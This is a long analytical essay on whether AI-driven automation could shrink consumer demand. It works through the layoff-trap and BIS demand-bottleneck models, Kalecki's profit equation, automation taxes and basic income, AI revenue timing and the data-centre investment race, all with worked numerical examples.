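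Albrecht (2026) argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that people will always have some work, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and ten times as productive at in-person care. A person who provides an hour of care gives up an hour of human coding, but AI providing the same care gives up ten human hours' worth of coding. Leaving the care to people therefore sacrifices less coding.

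The argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If an AI can do ten hours of a carer's work in one hour, and computing is so scarce that this hour costs $600, the carer can charge up to $60 an hour. If the price of the AI falls to $50 an hour, the carer can charge only $5. Albrecht accepts that wages for such tasks may fall. Even if everyone found a new job, much lower pay would leave a gap in consumer spending.

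**Lower prices.** If competition forces firms to pass half of the $1 trillion on to customers, the spending gap shrinks to $250 billion, because customers spend $400 billion of their half on other things and owners spend $150 billion of theirs. Where AI sellers keep only a small share of the pay, firms have more of the saving left to fund lower prices, so this offset could be largest in the cases that look worst in the earlier table.

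But firms with little competition can keep their prices up. Lower prices also don't reduce debts. If a family's pay and the price of everything it buys both fall by 5%, its mortgage payment stays the same and takes up more of its income.

When pay becomes AI revenue, consumer spending depends heavily on whether the rich owners who receive it run out of things they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas asks who will buy the extra output if wages collapse. According to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, he worries that owners may already have most of what they want, although he thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. The economist Tyler Cowen answers in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that rapid progress would create remarkable new things to buy.

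Many owners are also workers. A laid-off engineer with a large retirement account loses a salary but gains for as long as share prices keep rising. In Citrini's own figures, the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending. Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) warns that relying on this group makes the economy depend heavily on the fortunes of the rich.

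Borrowing $625 billion a year to fund government transfers would add about 2% of GDP to the federal deficit, which is already around 5%. The total of about 7% is well below the 15% that the government accepted during the pandemic, but this time the need could be permanent. If the government taxes owners instead, they spend less, so it has to transfer the whole $1 trillion to replace $500 billion of spending.

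Tax receipts would also shrink just as the need for transfers grew. If the government collects 30% of pay and 20% of profits, it loses $100 billion a year when $1 trillion of annual pay becomes profit. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) conclude that advanced AI could gradually erode the two main things governments tax, labour income and consumption. New taxes could fix this. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei would consider taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. Congress would have to act within months to prevent the slump that Citrini describes, but in that scenario it argues until the damage is done.

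Interest-rate cuts could end a slump by raising total spending, even if the displaced product manager never gets her old salary back. When loans get cheaper, more people buy houses, more firms build factories, and savers have less reason to save. Citrini dismisses rate cuts because cheaper loans can't make human intelligence scarce again. That is true, but rate cuts can raise spending without doing so. They work less well when people are too frightened to borrow, and central banks run out of room to cut as rates approach zero, because savers can then hold cash instead.

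### How the building boom supports profits

Investment is the offset that is already at work. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed why it matters so much. In a simple economy without a government or foreign trade, people earn either wages or profits, and they spend on consumption or investment:

Wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

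Profits = investment + owners' consumption

If companies invest $700 billion and owners consume $300 billion, total profits are $1 trillion. Kalecki argued that owners can decide how much to invest and consume, but not how much to earn, so their spending determines their profits.

This is a serious problem for the idea that payroll savings can fund the AI boom. Suppose all firms together cut wages by $1 trillion, workers had been spending all their pay, and owners don't invest or consume any more than before. Firms' sales then fall by as much as their costs, so total profits don't rise. In the earlier example, workers save part of their pay, so sales fall by only $800 billion and profits rise at first, but by $200 billion rather than the $1 trillion firms hoped for. One firm can still gain at the expense of others, and AI sellers may be among the winners. For firms as a whole to profit from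 cutting wages, other spending has to replace most of what workers no longer spend.

Right now the boom provides that spending. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the supplier records the sale immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over about five years, so total profits rise before any customer has paid for AI. American companies' equipment spending would be shrinking without AI, according to a Pantheon analysis reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). The consultancy RSM says the wider boom in capital spending has raised profits and employment.

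This support can fade even if investment doesn't fall. Suppose companies spend $700 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years. In the first year they deduct $140 billion for wear, so the boom adds $560 billion to total profits. By the fifth year they own five years' worth of equipment and deduct the full $700 billion, so the boom adds nothing. Builders and chip makers still sell as much as before, but only revenue from customers can now keep total profits up. If firms have cut a lot of payroll by then, those customers may be spending less, and the boom no longer hides the lost demand.

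Bedingfield's *Investment perspectives* uses a fuller version of Kalecki's equation to describe three American investment booms since the late 1980s, in commercial property, telecoms and housing. Each raised profits while it lasted and ended in losses and spending cuts. After the dotcom boom, the economy shrank by only 0.4%, but S&P 500 companies' earnings fell by more than half. Bedingfield admits that the equation explains past profits much better than it predicts future ones. Aberdeen Investments gives a 15% probability to a collapse in AI spending in which unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and GDP falls by 1.5% over three quarters.

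Government deficits can make up for some of the lost investment, because they also supply money that firms can earn. International Viewpoint quotes an estimate that deficits already account for more than half of American corporate profits.

AI investment supports domestic incomes less when the equipment is imported. If half of a $700 billion programme pays for chips and servers made abroad, only $350 billion supports incomes at home. Marcuard Family Office reports that the AI build-out has widened the American trade deficit, though Morningstar estimates that the build-out still contributed 0.4–0.6 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth in 2025.

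Trade figures overstate this leak because part of the price of an imported server returns to Nvidia. In the earlier example of a $50,000 server, $30,000 went back to Nvidia and only $20,000 stayed abroad. But the money comes back as profit, which adds less to American consumer spending than the same amount in wages would.

### The case against a collapse

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied to Citrini with real-time economic data (Fortune, 2026), which remain a strong argument. If AI were already destroying white-collar work in a self-reinforcing spiral, hiring plans should have collapsed. Cingari (2026) reports in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* that Peter Williams of 22V Research found no sign of this in February, and that white-collar job postings had stabilised after more than two years of weakness.

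Flight also argued that replacing millions of workers would take so much computing that its price would rise, and firms would stop once an agent cost more than a person. How soon this happens depends on the task. In the earlier four-hour example, an $8 run frees $138 of human time, so computing would have to cost 17 times as much before the firm went back to the worker. If the run were longer and cost $80, a 70% increase would be enough. Rising prices would limit replacement, but they would stop the cheapest kinds last, and new data centres would weaken the effect.

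Albrecht's main objection is that Citrini overlooks the buyers in every market, whose gains from falling prices limit the spiral. When ServiceNow, a software company in the scenario, loses $10 million of sales, its customers save $10 million. When the price of legal or financial advice falls, people who could never afford it start to buy it.

Albrecht also rejects "Ghost GDP", because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of someone's income. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 people, its owners receive the money and either spend or save it. GDP can't keep rising while every kind of spending falls.

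Albrecht is right about the accounting, and adds that data centre investment absorbs what owners save. Citrini's numbers make this second point less convincing. A 10-point fall in the labour share would move about $3.2 trillion a year from workers to owners at today's output. If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar and owners spend 30, as assumed earlier, consumption would fall by $1.6 trillion. Investment would have to rise by that much to make up the difference, but hyperscalers in Citrini's scenario spend $150–200 billion a quarter, which is no more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend now.

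Other critics appeal to Say's law, the principle that production creates the income to buy what it produces. *The Citrini effect* (2026) traces the dispute to the early nineteenth century, when David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus argued about whether an economy could produce too much of everything. Ricardo thought there could be too much of one good, such as food, but not of everything at once, because a farmer who grows more food can exchange it for more cloth. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that the income AI generates must go to someone, who is likely to spend it.

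Cowen argues that AI owners can't keep earning billions from a huge supply of goods unless people can afford to buy them. The building boom can delay the need for those customers for a few years, but it can't remove it.

### When owners save the money

Whoever receives the income may not spend it soon. John Maynard Keynes pointed out that a firm can sell its goods and hold on to the cash. A household can also save what it earns. Normally, extra saving pushes interest rates down until firms and home buyers borrow the money and spend it. If rates can't fall far enough, output and employment fall instead.

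*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) gives an example in which automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and could raise output by 10%. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by the full 10%. If it holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, their formula implies that output falls by 7%. The gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from demand, because the technology is the same in both cases. Fornaro and Wolf chose simple numbers to illustrate the slump, which they treat as a possibility, not as the most likely outcome.

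Fornaro and Wolf find two reasons why a central bank might not cut rates enough. At first, automation can raise inflation. Firms want fewer workers, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, so prices have to rise instead, and a central bank that worries about inflation will hesitate to cut rates. Later, consumption may be so weak that rates would need to fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to keep and leave them with more to spend.

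Neither problem looks close today. MacDonell argued in February that the Federal Reserve had room to cut rates, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that borrowing was getting more expensive while AI spending competed for capital. If owners were saving more than anyone wanted to borrow, long-term rates should be falling. *The Citrini effect* similarly argues that AI companies badly need cash to build data centres and don't want to hoard it.

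Citrini's strongest claims therefore fail, because income doesn't disappear into "Ghost GDP", and falling prices, new investment and policy all slow the spiral. But its critics go too far when they treat Say's law as a guarantee. Shifting income from workers to owners reduces consumption unless something replaces it, and most of the replacements take time. Ordinary rate cuts and benefits could probably offset a loss of $200 billion a year, as in Shah's case. A loss of more than $1 trillion within two or three years, just as data centre construction slowed, would be much harder to offset.

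AI sellers can do well even if different people do the spending, as long as total spending holds up. If owners buy another $500 billion of houses, travel and machinery, the firms that supply them can still pay for AI agents. Supermarkets and restaurants in areas with many laid-off office workers would sell less and have less to spend on AI. The former product manager would still be earning $135,000 a year less than before.

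## Models in which automation shrinks its own market

Firms that expect layoffs to cost them customers could lay off fewer people, but in Citrini's scenario they don't hold back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to explain why. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but loses only a small part of the sales that disappear with the worker's pay, and other firms lose the rest.

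### The layoff trap step by step

The model has N identical firms. At first people do all the jobs, and each firm then chooses the share of its jobs to automate, α. The choice depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | A worker's yearly pay | $100,000 |
| c | Yearly cost of AI that does the same job | $30,000 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated job | $70,000 |
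| λ | Share of pay that workers spend on these firms' products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales that all the firms together lose per automated job | $35,000 |
| k | How quickly further jobs become harder to automate | $100,000 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas specify only λ, η and the ratio c/w = 0.3 in their example. Setting the wage and k at $100,000 each converts the example to dollars. With this k, fitting AI into one more job costs $10,000 when a firm has automated 10% of its jobs and $50,000 when it has automated half.

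Suppose a firm is deciding whether to automate one more job:

1. It saves s.
2. All the firms together lose ℓ of sales. They charge the same price and sell the same amount, so this firm loses only ℓ/N.
3. Fitting the AI into the job costs kα.

The firm keeps automating until the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, so s = ℓ/N + kα. Solving for α gives the share it chooses:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales, and the share that maximises their combined profit is:

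α = (s − ℓ) / k

With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm in the example automates 70% of its jobs. That is twice the 35% that would maximize the firms' combined profits, even before counting the effects on workers.

The next table shows how the result depends on the number of firms. Amounts are yearly averages per job, counting all the jobs a firm had before it automated any.

| Number of firms | Share automated | Spending on AI per original job | Change in profit per original job |
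|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $10,500 | +$6,100 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $15,750 | +$4,600 |
| 7 | 65% | $19,500 | +$1,600 |
| Very many | 70% | $21,000 | none |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, so it automates only the share of jobs that is best for firms jointly. In the last row, each firm saves $49,000 per original job but spends $24,500 on integrating the AI and loses $24,500 of sales, so it is no better off than if no firm had automated. AI sellers benefit because they sell twice as much as they would if their customers could coordinate.

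Firms can even end up worse off than before they automated. Suppose two firms can automate jobs without any integration work, AI costs $60,000 per job, and workers spend 80% of their pay on the two firms' products. Each automated job saves $40,000 but reduces the firms' combined sales by $56,000, or $28,000 each. The table shows how one firm's profit per job changes when each firm automates all of its jobs or none.

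| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its workers** | no change | −$28,000 |
| **Firm automates** | +$12,000 | −$16,000 |

Each firm is $12,000 better off if it automates, whatever its rival does, so both automate and both lose $16,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, since each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

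Cheap AI makes the trap less damaging for the firms that buy it, but AI sellers earn less. In the earlier four-hour task, sellers received only 6% of the wages that AI saved. If c is 6% of the wage and the other values stay as in the many-firm example, firms automate 94% of jobs, although 59% would be best for them as a group. Each firm still gains about $11,300 per original job, but would gain $17,400 if all firms stopped at 59%. AI sellers receive only $5,600 per original job.

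### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The assumption that workers spend half their pay on these firms' products is unrealistic for a single industry. An insurer's staff might spend 3% of their pay on insurance. Each automated job would then cost the insurers only $2,100 in sales, and the best share to automate for the insurers as a group would be 68%, almost the same as the 70% they choose. Restaurants, car makers and other firms outside the industry would lose most of the workers' spending. For this reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with one sector understates the problem.

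That argument is sound, but it requires the model's "sector" to be close to the whole economy. It is harder to assume that nobody else in a whole economy spends the money that workers lose. In the basic model, for example, payments for AI never come back as sales, although AI sellers pay engineers, builders and shareholders who buy things. Suppose half the money paid for AI returns to the firms as sales. The net loss per automated job then falls from $35,000 to $20,000, and the jointly best share of jobs to automate rises from 35% to 50%. Firms still automate 70% of jobs, but each gains $10,500 per original job instead of nothing.

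The basic model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension. When integration is free, automation does not reduce total sales if owners spend at least a share ℓ/s of their profits on these products. That share is half in the many-firm example and 140% in the two-firm example, where owners could not make up the loss even by spending all their profits. When integration is costly, owners' spending makes firms act as if they had fewer competitors, which reduces automation slightly. If owners spend 30% of their profits this way, the seven firms in the table automate 63% of their jobs instead of 65%.

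Another strong assumption is that output is fixed. Replacing workers with AI does not change how much firms produce, and firms always sell all of it at whatever price buyers will pay, so lost demand only lowers the price. Buyers then get the same products for less money, but the model leaves out this benefit because it measures losses only in money incomes. The claim that over-automation hurts both workers and owners therefore refers to wages and profits, and the real loss, after accounting for lower prices, is smaller.

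In another extension, AI produces more than the worker it replaces. This gives each firm another reason to automate, because it expects the extra output to win customers from its rivals. When all firms do this, their market shares stay the same, but the gap widens between how much work they automate and how much would be best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure leaves out what consumers gain from the extra output.

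Falling wages narrow the gap between the share of jobs firms automate and the share that would be jointly best, but they don't close it. If pay in the many-firm example drops from $100,000 to $60,000, the saving falls to $30,000 and the lost sales to $21,000. Firms then automate 30% of jobs when 9% would be jointly best, a gap of 21 percentage points, down from 35. But the workers who keep their jobs take a 40% pay cut. New firms entering the market don't help, since each one reduces the share of the lost sales that any single firm bears.

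So far there is little evidence that any firms are caught in the trap. The clearest sign would be falling profits across an industry whose firms are laying off large numbers of people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. Rising profits at a single company, such as Block's after it cut its staff, don't refute the model, because the firm in the table that automates while its rival keeps its workers also earns more.

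### An automation tax and basic income

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated job can make each firm pay for the sales that its automation takes from the others. In the many-firm example, the tax is $35,000, which raises the cost of AI from $30,000 to $65,000 per job. Firms then automate 35% of jobs, the share that is best for them jointly. If the government returns the tax revenue to firms in equal lump sums, each gains about $6,100 per original job. The tax also cuts AI sellers' revenue by half.

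Such a tax would be hard to run. The government would have to measure how many jobs each firm had automated, and a country that taxed automation when others didn't could push it abroad. If AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, the tax has to be higher.

Other policies do less in the model. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in their firms helps only partly, because much of the lost demand still falls on other firms. Retraining raises η, which reduces the lost sales. If laid-off workers ended up in better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little.

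A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone, doesn't change the incentive to automate. Employed and laid-off people receive the same amount, so automating one more job still costs the firms $35,000 in sales. The payment does support people's living standards and firms' profits.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income and founded the Income To Support All Foundation, replied that this conclusion was built into the assumptions. He argues that a basic income also raises η, because people who can count on it can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a good job. He also thinks recipients would spend more on things made by people, a choice the model can't represent. He doesn't see the two policies as competing, since a tax on automation could pay for the basic income.

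Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income. But Santens's claim about η needs evidence, because a basic income could raise or lower it. A laid-off accountant might retrain and earn more later, or wait longer for a good job and earn less in the meantime. Santens cites research showing that Alaska's yearly payment to residents left overall employment unchanged and slightly increased part-time work. This suggests that the payment didn't discourage work, but it doesn't show that laid-off workers recover more of their pay. Even if a basic income raised η from 0.3 to 0.5, the jointly best share in the many-firm example would be 45%, and firms would still choose 70%.

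### When weak sales stop the investment

In the layoff trap, firms decide only once. A model described in *Progress and peril* (2026), part of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, follows the economy to 2060. The economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who built the model, assumes that firms pay in advance to automate the next task, and only if they expect enough profit from later sales. The model's two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, spend different shares of their income.

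Suppose a company can spend $10 million on an AI system that would bring in $3 million of profit a year for five years. At a 10% cost of capital, those profits are worth $11.4 million today, so the company invests. If the AI works just as well but lost wages reduce demand and cut expected profits by a fifth, those profits are worth only $9.1 million and the company does not invest.

Depending on how many tasks AI can take over and how much innovation relies on consumer spending, the model produces four scenarios:

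| Scenario | Growth | Labour share | Interest rate that keeps the economy in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Highest of the four, with the productivity boost | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed margin | Higher than in the two scenarios below | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
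| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

In the demand bottleneck, automation first raises productivity and speeds up growth. Meanwhile, income moves from workers to owners, who invest more of it in AI and consume less of it. Companies foresee that their market will shrink, so they stop paying to automate more tasks. Productivity then stalls, and growth ends up slower than under business as usual.

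Even the modest-sounding productivity boost would be unusual. According to the BIS, trend growth hasn't permanently risen since the Industrial Revolution. Which scenario is most likely depends on things nobody can yet measure well, including how far AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete.

The two models imply different outcomes for people who invest in AI. In the layoff trap, firms keep buying AI while their own profits fall, so AI sellers get their revenue and the buyers' shareholders bear the losses. In the demand bottleneck, companies stop investing in further automation, so AI sellers lose the growth they expected. Someone who owns shares in every company loses in both cases, but someone who owns shares only in AI sellers could do well in the first.

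The difference comes from how a firm recovers the cost of AI. In the layoff trap, a firm recovers it at once through a lower wage bill, and it still needs to cut costs when its sales are falling. In the BIS model, a firm has already spent the money and needs years of sales to recover it. The layoff trap better describes an insurer that buys tokens month by month, and the BIS model better describes a company deciding whether to build a data centre or train a new model. Both could therefore be right at once. Insurers might keep replacing clerks with AI agents while cloud companies cancel their next data centres.

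The layoff trap model probably makes AI sellers' revenue look too secure, though, because it assumes that output never changes. An insurer that sells 20% fewer policies has fewer claims letters for an AI agent to write, so it buys fewer tokens. Some companies that buy AI may also go bankrupt.

AI companies can also get trapped in a spending race. If investors expect only a few companies to dominate the market, each company has a reason to outspend the others, although they can't all win. In a separate model of this race by Rungcharoenkitkul, more capital spending reduces the companies' combined surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments). If AI turns out only half as productive as hoped and some of the financing fails, the surplus can become negative, even if AI doesn't reduce consumer spending.

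### Redistribution and the liquidity trap

Fornaro and Wolf assume that workers spend everything they earn, while owners also value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

In their earlier example, output falls by 7% if the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant. Kalecki's equation explains why, with profits written as capital's share of output:

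Capital's share × output = owners' consumption + investment

Suppose output is 100, capital's share is 40%, and owners consume and invest 40 in total. Automation then raises capital's share to 43%. If owners still consume and invest 40, output falls to 40 / 0.43, or about 93. Workers' income drops from 60 to 53, because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total. Owners still receive 40, so as a group they gain nothing from automation, though each firm had good reason to automate. Fornaro and Wolf call this the paradox of productivity.

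If the central bank keeps everyone employed and output rises to 110 instead, workers earn about 63, even though their share has fallen to 57%. The layoff trap, by contrast, has no interest rates or central bank, and only a tax can fully correct firms' choices in it.

But the central bank may not be able to cut rates far enough. If inflation is 2% and the central bank can't set its rate below zero, the lowest possible rate after inflation is −2%. If full employment requires −3%, the economy is in a liquidity trap and output falls. Firms that expect low sales then invest less, which reduces demand further.

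In this model, faster automation at first raises the interest rate that full employment requires, because firms invest in new equipment. Once much of the equipment is in place, weak consumption by workers lowers that rate. High interest rates during an investment boom are therefore poor evidence that demand will hold up afterwards.

Automation cannot shrink its own market in a model that assumes enough demand from the start. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) sets output at whatever the economy can produce and lets investment absorb all saving. The problem then is who owns the profits. In simulations of a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, AI licence fees worth about an eighth of output go abroad, and foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. Consumers there could lose spending power even if world demand stayed strong.

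Whether automation shrinks its own market therefore depends heavily on what happens to the money owners save. Wossnig assumes that this money always finances investment. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, interest rates determine whether it does, and in the BIS model it depends on whether companies expect future sales.

### How much owners spend out of AI wealth

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates that each extra dollar of AI wealth adds about 1.6 cents to American consumption. AI wealth here means a rise in share prices that reflects the profits investors expect.

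The calculation uses two facts. The wealthiest tenth of Americans own 87.4% of shares, and everyone else owns 12.6%. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the fifth of households with the highest incomes spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while other households spend 7.5 cents. Bayraktar applies the lower figure to the wealthiest tenth:

0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents = 1.6 cents

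If AI added $1 trillion to the value of shares, consumption would rise by about $16 billion. This figure is approximate because the wealthiest tenth and the highest-paid fifth are not exactly the same people.

The 1.6 cents is spending per dollar of share value, which reflects many years of profit, while the 80 cents that workers were assumed to spend is per dollar of a single year's pay. Comparing the two directly would therefore exaggerate the loss of demand. If shares trade at 25 times yearly profit, an extra dollar of profit each year adds $25 to share values. If households then spend 1.6 cents a year for each dollar of that increase, consumption rises by about 40 cents a year. That is about half of what workers would have spent, but more than the 30 cents assumed earlier for owners.

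Bayraktar also tries to estimate whether AI currently adds to demand or reduces it. For each dollar of AI wealth, he starts with the 1.6 cents, adds half a cent for wage gains across the economy, and subtracts 2.5 cents for the pay of workers who lose out, which leaves a loss of about 0.4 cents. The 1.6 cents is better supported than the two wage figures, which are assumptions, and a modest change to either of them would be enough to turn the loss into a gain.

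Spending out of share wealth can also reverse quickly. If investors lose confidence in AI and share prices fall, shareholders may cut their spending before company profits change, and the laid-off workers won't get their jobs back to replace that spending.

### Could automation pay for itself?

Workers matter to AI investment as savers as well as consumers. Their pension contributions and bank deposits help finance companies, so automation that reduces their pay can reduce the money available for more automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when investment could continue without this money, a point they call automation breakaway.

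Their model distinguishes ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, from artificial labour, meaning AI that does the work of people but that investors can own and expand like a machine. Breakaway happens when:

Saving out of income from capital and artificial labour ≥ investment needed to maintain and extend automation

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 55 and owners of capital and artificial labour earn 45. If owners save 40% of their income, they can invest 18. If automation requires an investment of 22 a year, workers or someone else must supply the other 4. Once owners' income rises to 55, their saving reaches 22 and they can finance automation without outside money.

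Breakaway can happen even when the economy shrinks. Suppose the next round of automation reduces output from 100 to 98, raises owners' income from 55 to 57 and increases the investment needed from 22 to 22.5. Owners now save 22.8, which still covers the investment. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen whenever the shift of income towards owners is large enough to outweigh the lost output.

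In the model, more artificial labour always adds to owners' saving, but it lowers workers' income if AI can easily replace them and raises it if AI and workers depend on each other. It can also make sense for investors to rely less on workers' savings before those savings run out, because investors can see that workers' incomes will fall.

Edhan and Hellman ask whether owners could pay for more automation, but the demand bottleneck arises because companies no longer expect to profit from it, even if they can pay for it. Owners could in principle keep automation going by buying mostly from one another, with AI companies ordering more chips, power plants and robots to produce more of the same. Their sales would then depend much less on consumers, but only for as long as they kept investing.

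The current boom doesn't finance itself in this sense. BIS reports that the five largest hyperscalers' spending commitments are growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and some have borrowed to cover the difference. Part of the borrowed money comes from the pension funds and insurers that invest workers' savings.

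## Whether the revenue can arrive in time

A data centre can lose money even with enough customers if they come too late. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology companies generally expect an AI chip to bring in revenue for five or six years, after which they write its value down to zero. Earlier technologies took far longer than that to spread. In 1900 about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories was electric, and the share took another 30 years to reach 80%. Owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric one, and the larger gains came after they worked out how to rearrange the factory floor.

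New technologies often follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. On a standard S-curve through those two points, electricity's share of factory power would have risen from 5% to about 10% in the first five years. If electric motors had worn out as quickly as AI chips, the first ones would have worn out when electricity supplied only about a tenth of factory power.

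The next table shows how a delay affects the cash that $1 trillion of equipment must earn to provide a 10% return. The amounts are per year, after running costs, once the equipment is fully in use.

| | Equipment lasts 5 years | Equipment lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fully used from the start | $264 billion | $230 billion |
| Half empty for the first two years | $342 billion | $287 billion |
| Empty for the first two years | $487 billion | $382 billion |

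Two years without revenue raise the annual revenue target for five-year equipment by 84%, because revenue from the other three years has to cover the full cost. If the equipment lasts an extra year, the target falls, but not enough to offset the two lost years.

Owners don't face this problem while computing is scarce. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice, so owners could find a user for a working chip almost at once. The danger is greater for equipment that companies are ordering now, which will need customers in 2028 and later.

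### How fast AI is spreading

AI is spreading faster than electricity did, though by some measures not fast enough. In St. Louis Fed surveys, the share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If adoption follows an S-curve at that pace, the share would reach about 20% after five more years and 80% after about 16. Electricity in factories took 28 years to make the same increase.

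However, hours of use are an imperfect guide to revenue, because an agent running overnight uses a lot of computing without adding to the time people spend using AI. Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times what they did then, so AI sellers can earn more even while many firms are still experimenting.

*The State of the AI Economy*, which summarises research by Exponential View, puts generative AI revenue at $110 billion in 2025 and on track for $175 billion in 2026. It describes this growth as three times faster than for any earlier technology, including the internet. It also reports quarterly growth of around 35% for over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the annual totals. Growth of 35% a quarter would more than triple revenue in a year, but the totals show a rise of 59% from 2025 to 2026.

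The difference matters a great deal for timing:

| Growth from $175 billion | Time to reach $660 billion (equipment bought so far) | Time to reach $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 59% a year | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 35% a quarter | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the slower rate, revenue reaches $2.5 trillion about when today's chips wear out. At the faster rate, it reaches that level years before they wear out. But few industries keep growing that fast once they are large, and OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow in October and November.

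OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, which gives some reason for optimism. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, had expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected too little.

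Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were further off, at 20 points too low.

Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These leaders influence the investment more than superforecasters do, so progress can beat most people's expectations and still be too slow to pay for the data centres. Better models don't guarantee more sales. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but that autumn OpenAI's customers still weren't increasing their spending.

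### The investment race

Some executives have few doubts. Wachter and Wachter note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has envisioned the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. But companies with doubts may also keep spending, because they could lose the market to a rival if they stopped.

A simple contest shows why. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $3 trillion over the life of their equipment, after running costs. Each company's expected share of the market equals its share of total spending. If a company spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is:

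$3 trillion × x / (x + Y) − x

When each of the five companies chooses the spending x that is best for itself, each spends $480 billion. Each expects to win a fifth of the market. That fifth is worth $600 billion, which leaves a profit of $120 billion. If they all halved their spending, their shares would stay the same and each would make $360 billion. But no company cuts, because if only one halved its spending, its share would drop to 11% and its profit to about $93 billion.

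More competitors make the total worse:

| Companies in the race | Total spending | Combined profit if the market is worth $3 trillion | Combined profit if it is worth $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | none |
| 3 | $2.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| 5 | $2.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion | −$0.9 trillion |

The last column assumes that the companies learn the true size of the market only after they have spent the money.

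Rungcharoenkitkul's model, in *The AI investment race* (2026), works on the same principle but adds debt, early commitments and shares that the companies own in one another. He compares two scenarios for commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In "AI delivers", companies earn all the revenue they hoped for. In "AI disappoints", AI is half as productive, some partnerships between labs and cloud companies break up, and companies in debt have to sell equipment cheaply. This is the scenario in which the sector's shrinking surplus can turn negative.

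Forced sales make a bust worse because AI hardware has few other uses. A bankrupt airline can sell its planes to an airline in another country, but the natural buyers of 100,000 used AI chips are other AI companies, which would probably also be short of cash in a bust. Committing early gives a company a head start but leaves it less time to learn whether demand will be there. Shortages of chips and electricity also lead companies to commit early, since they sign long contracts to secure their supply.

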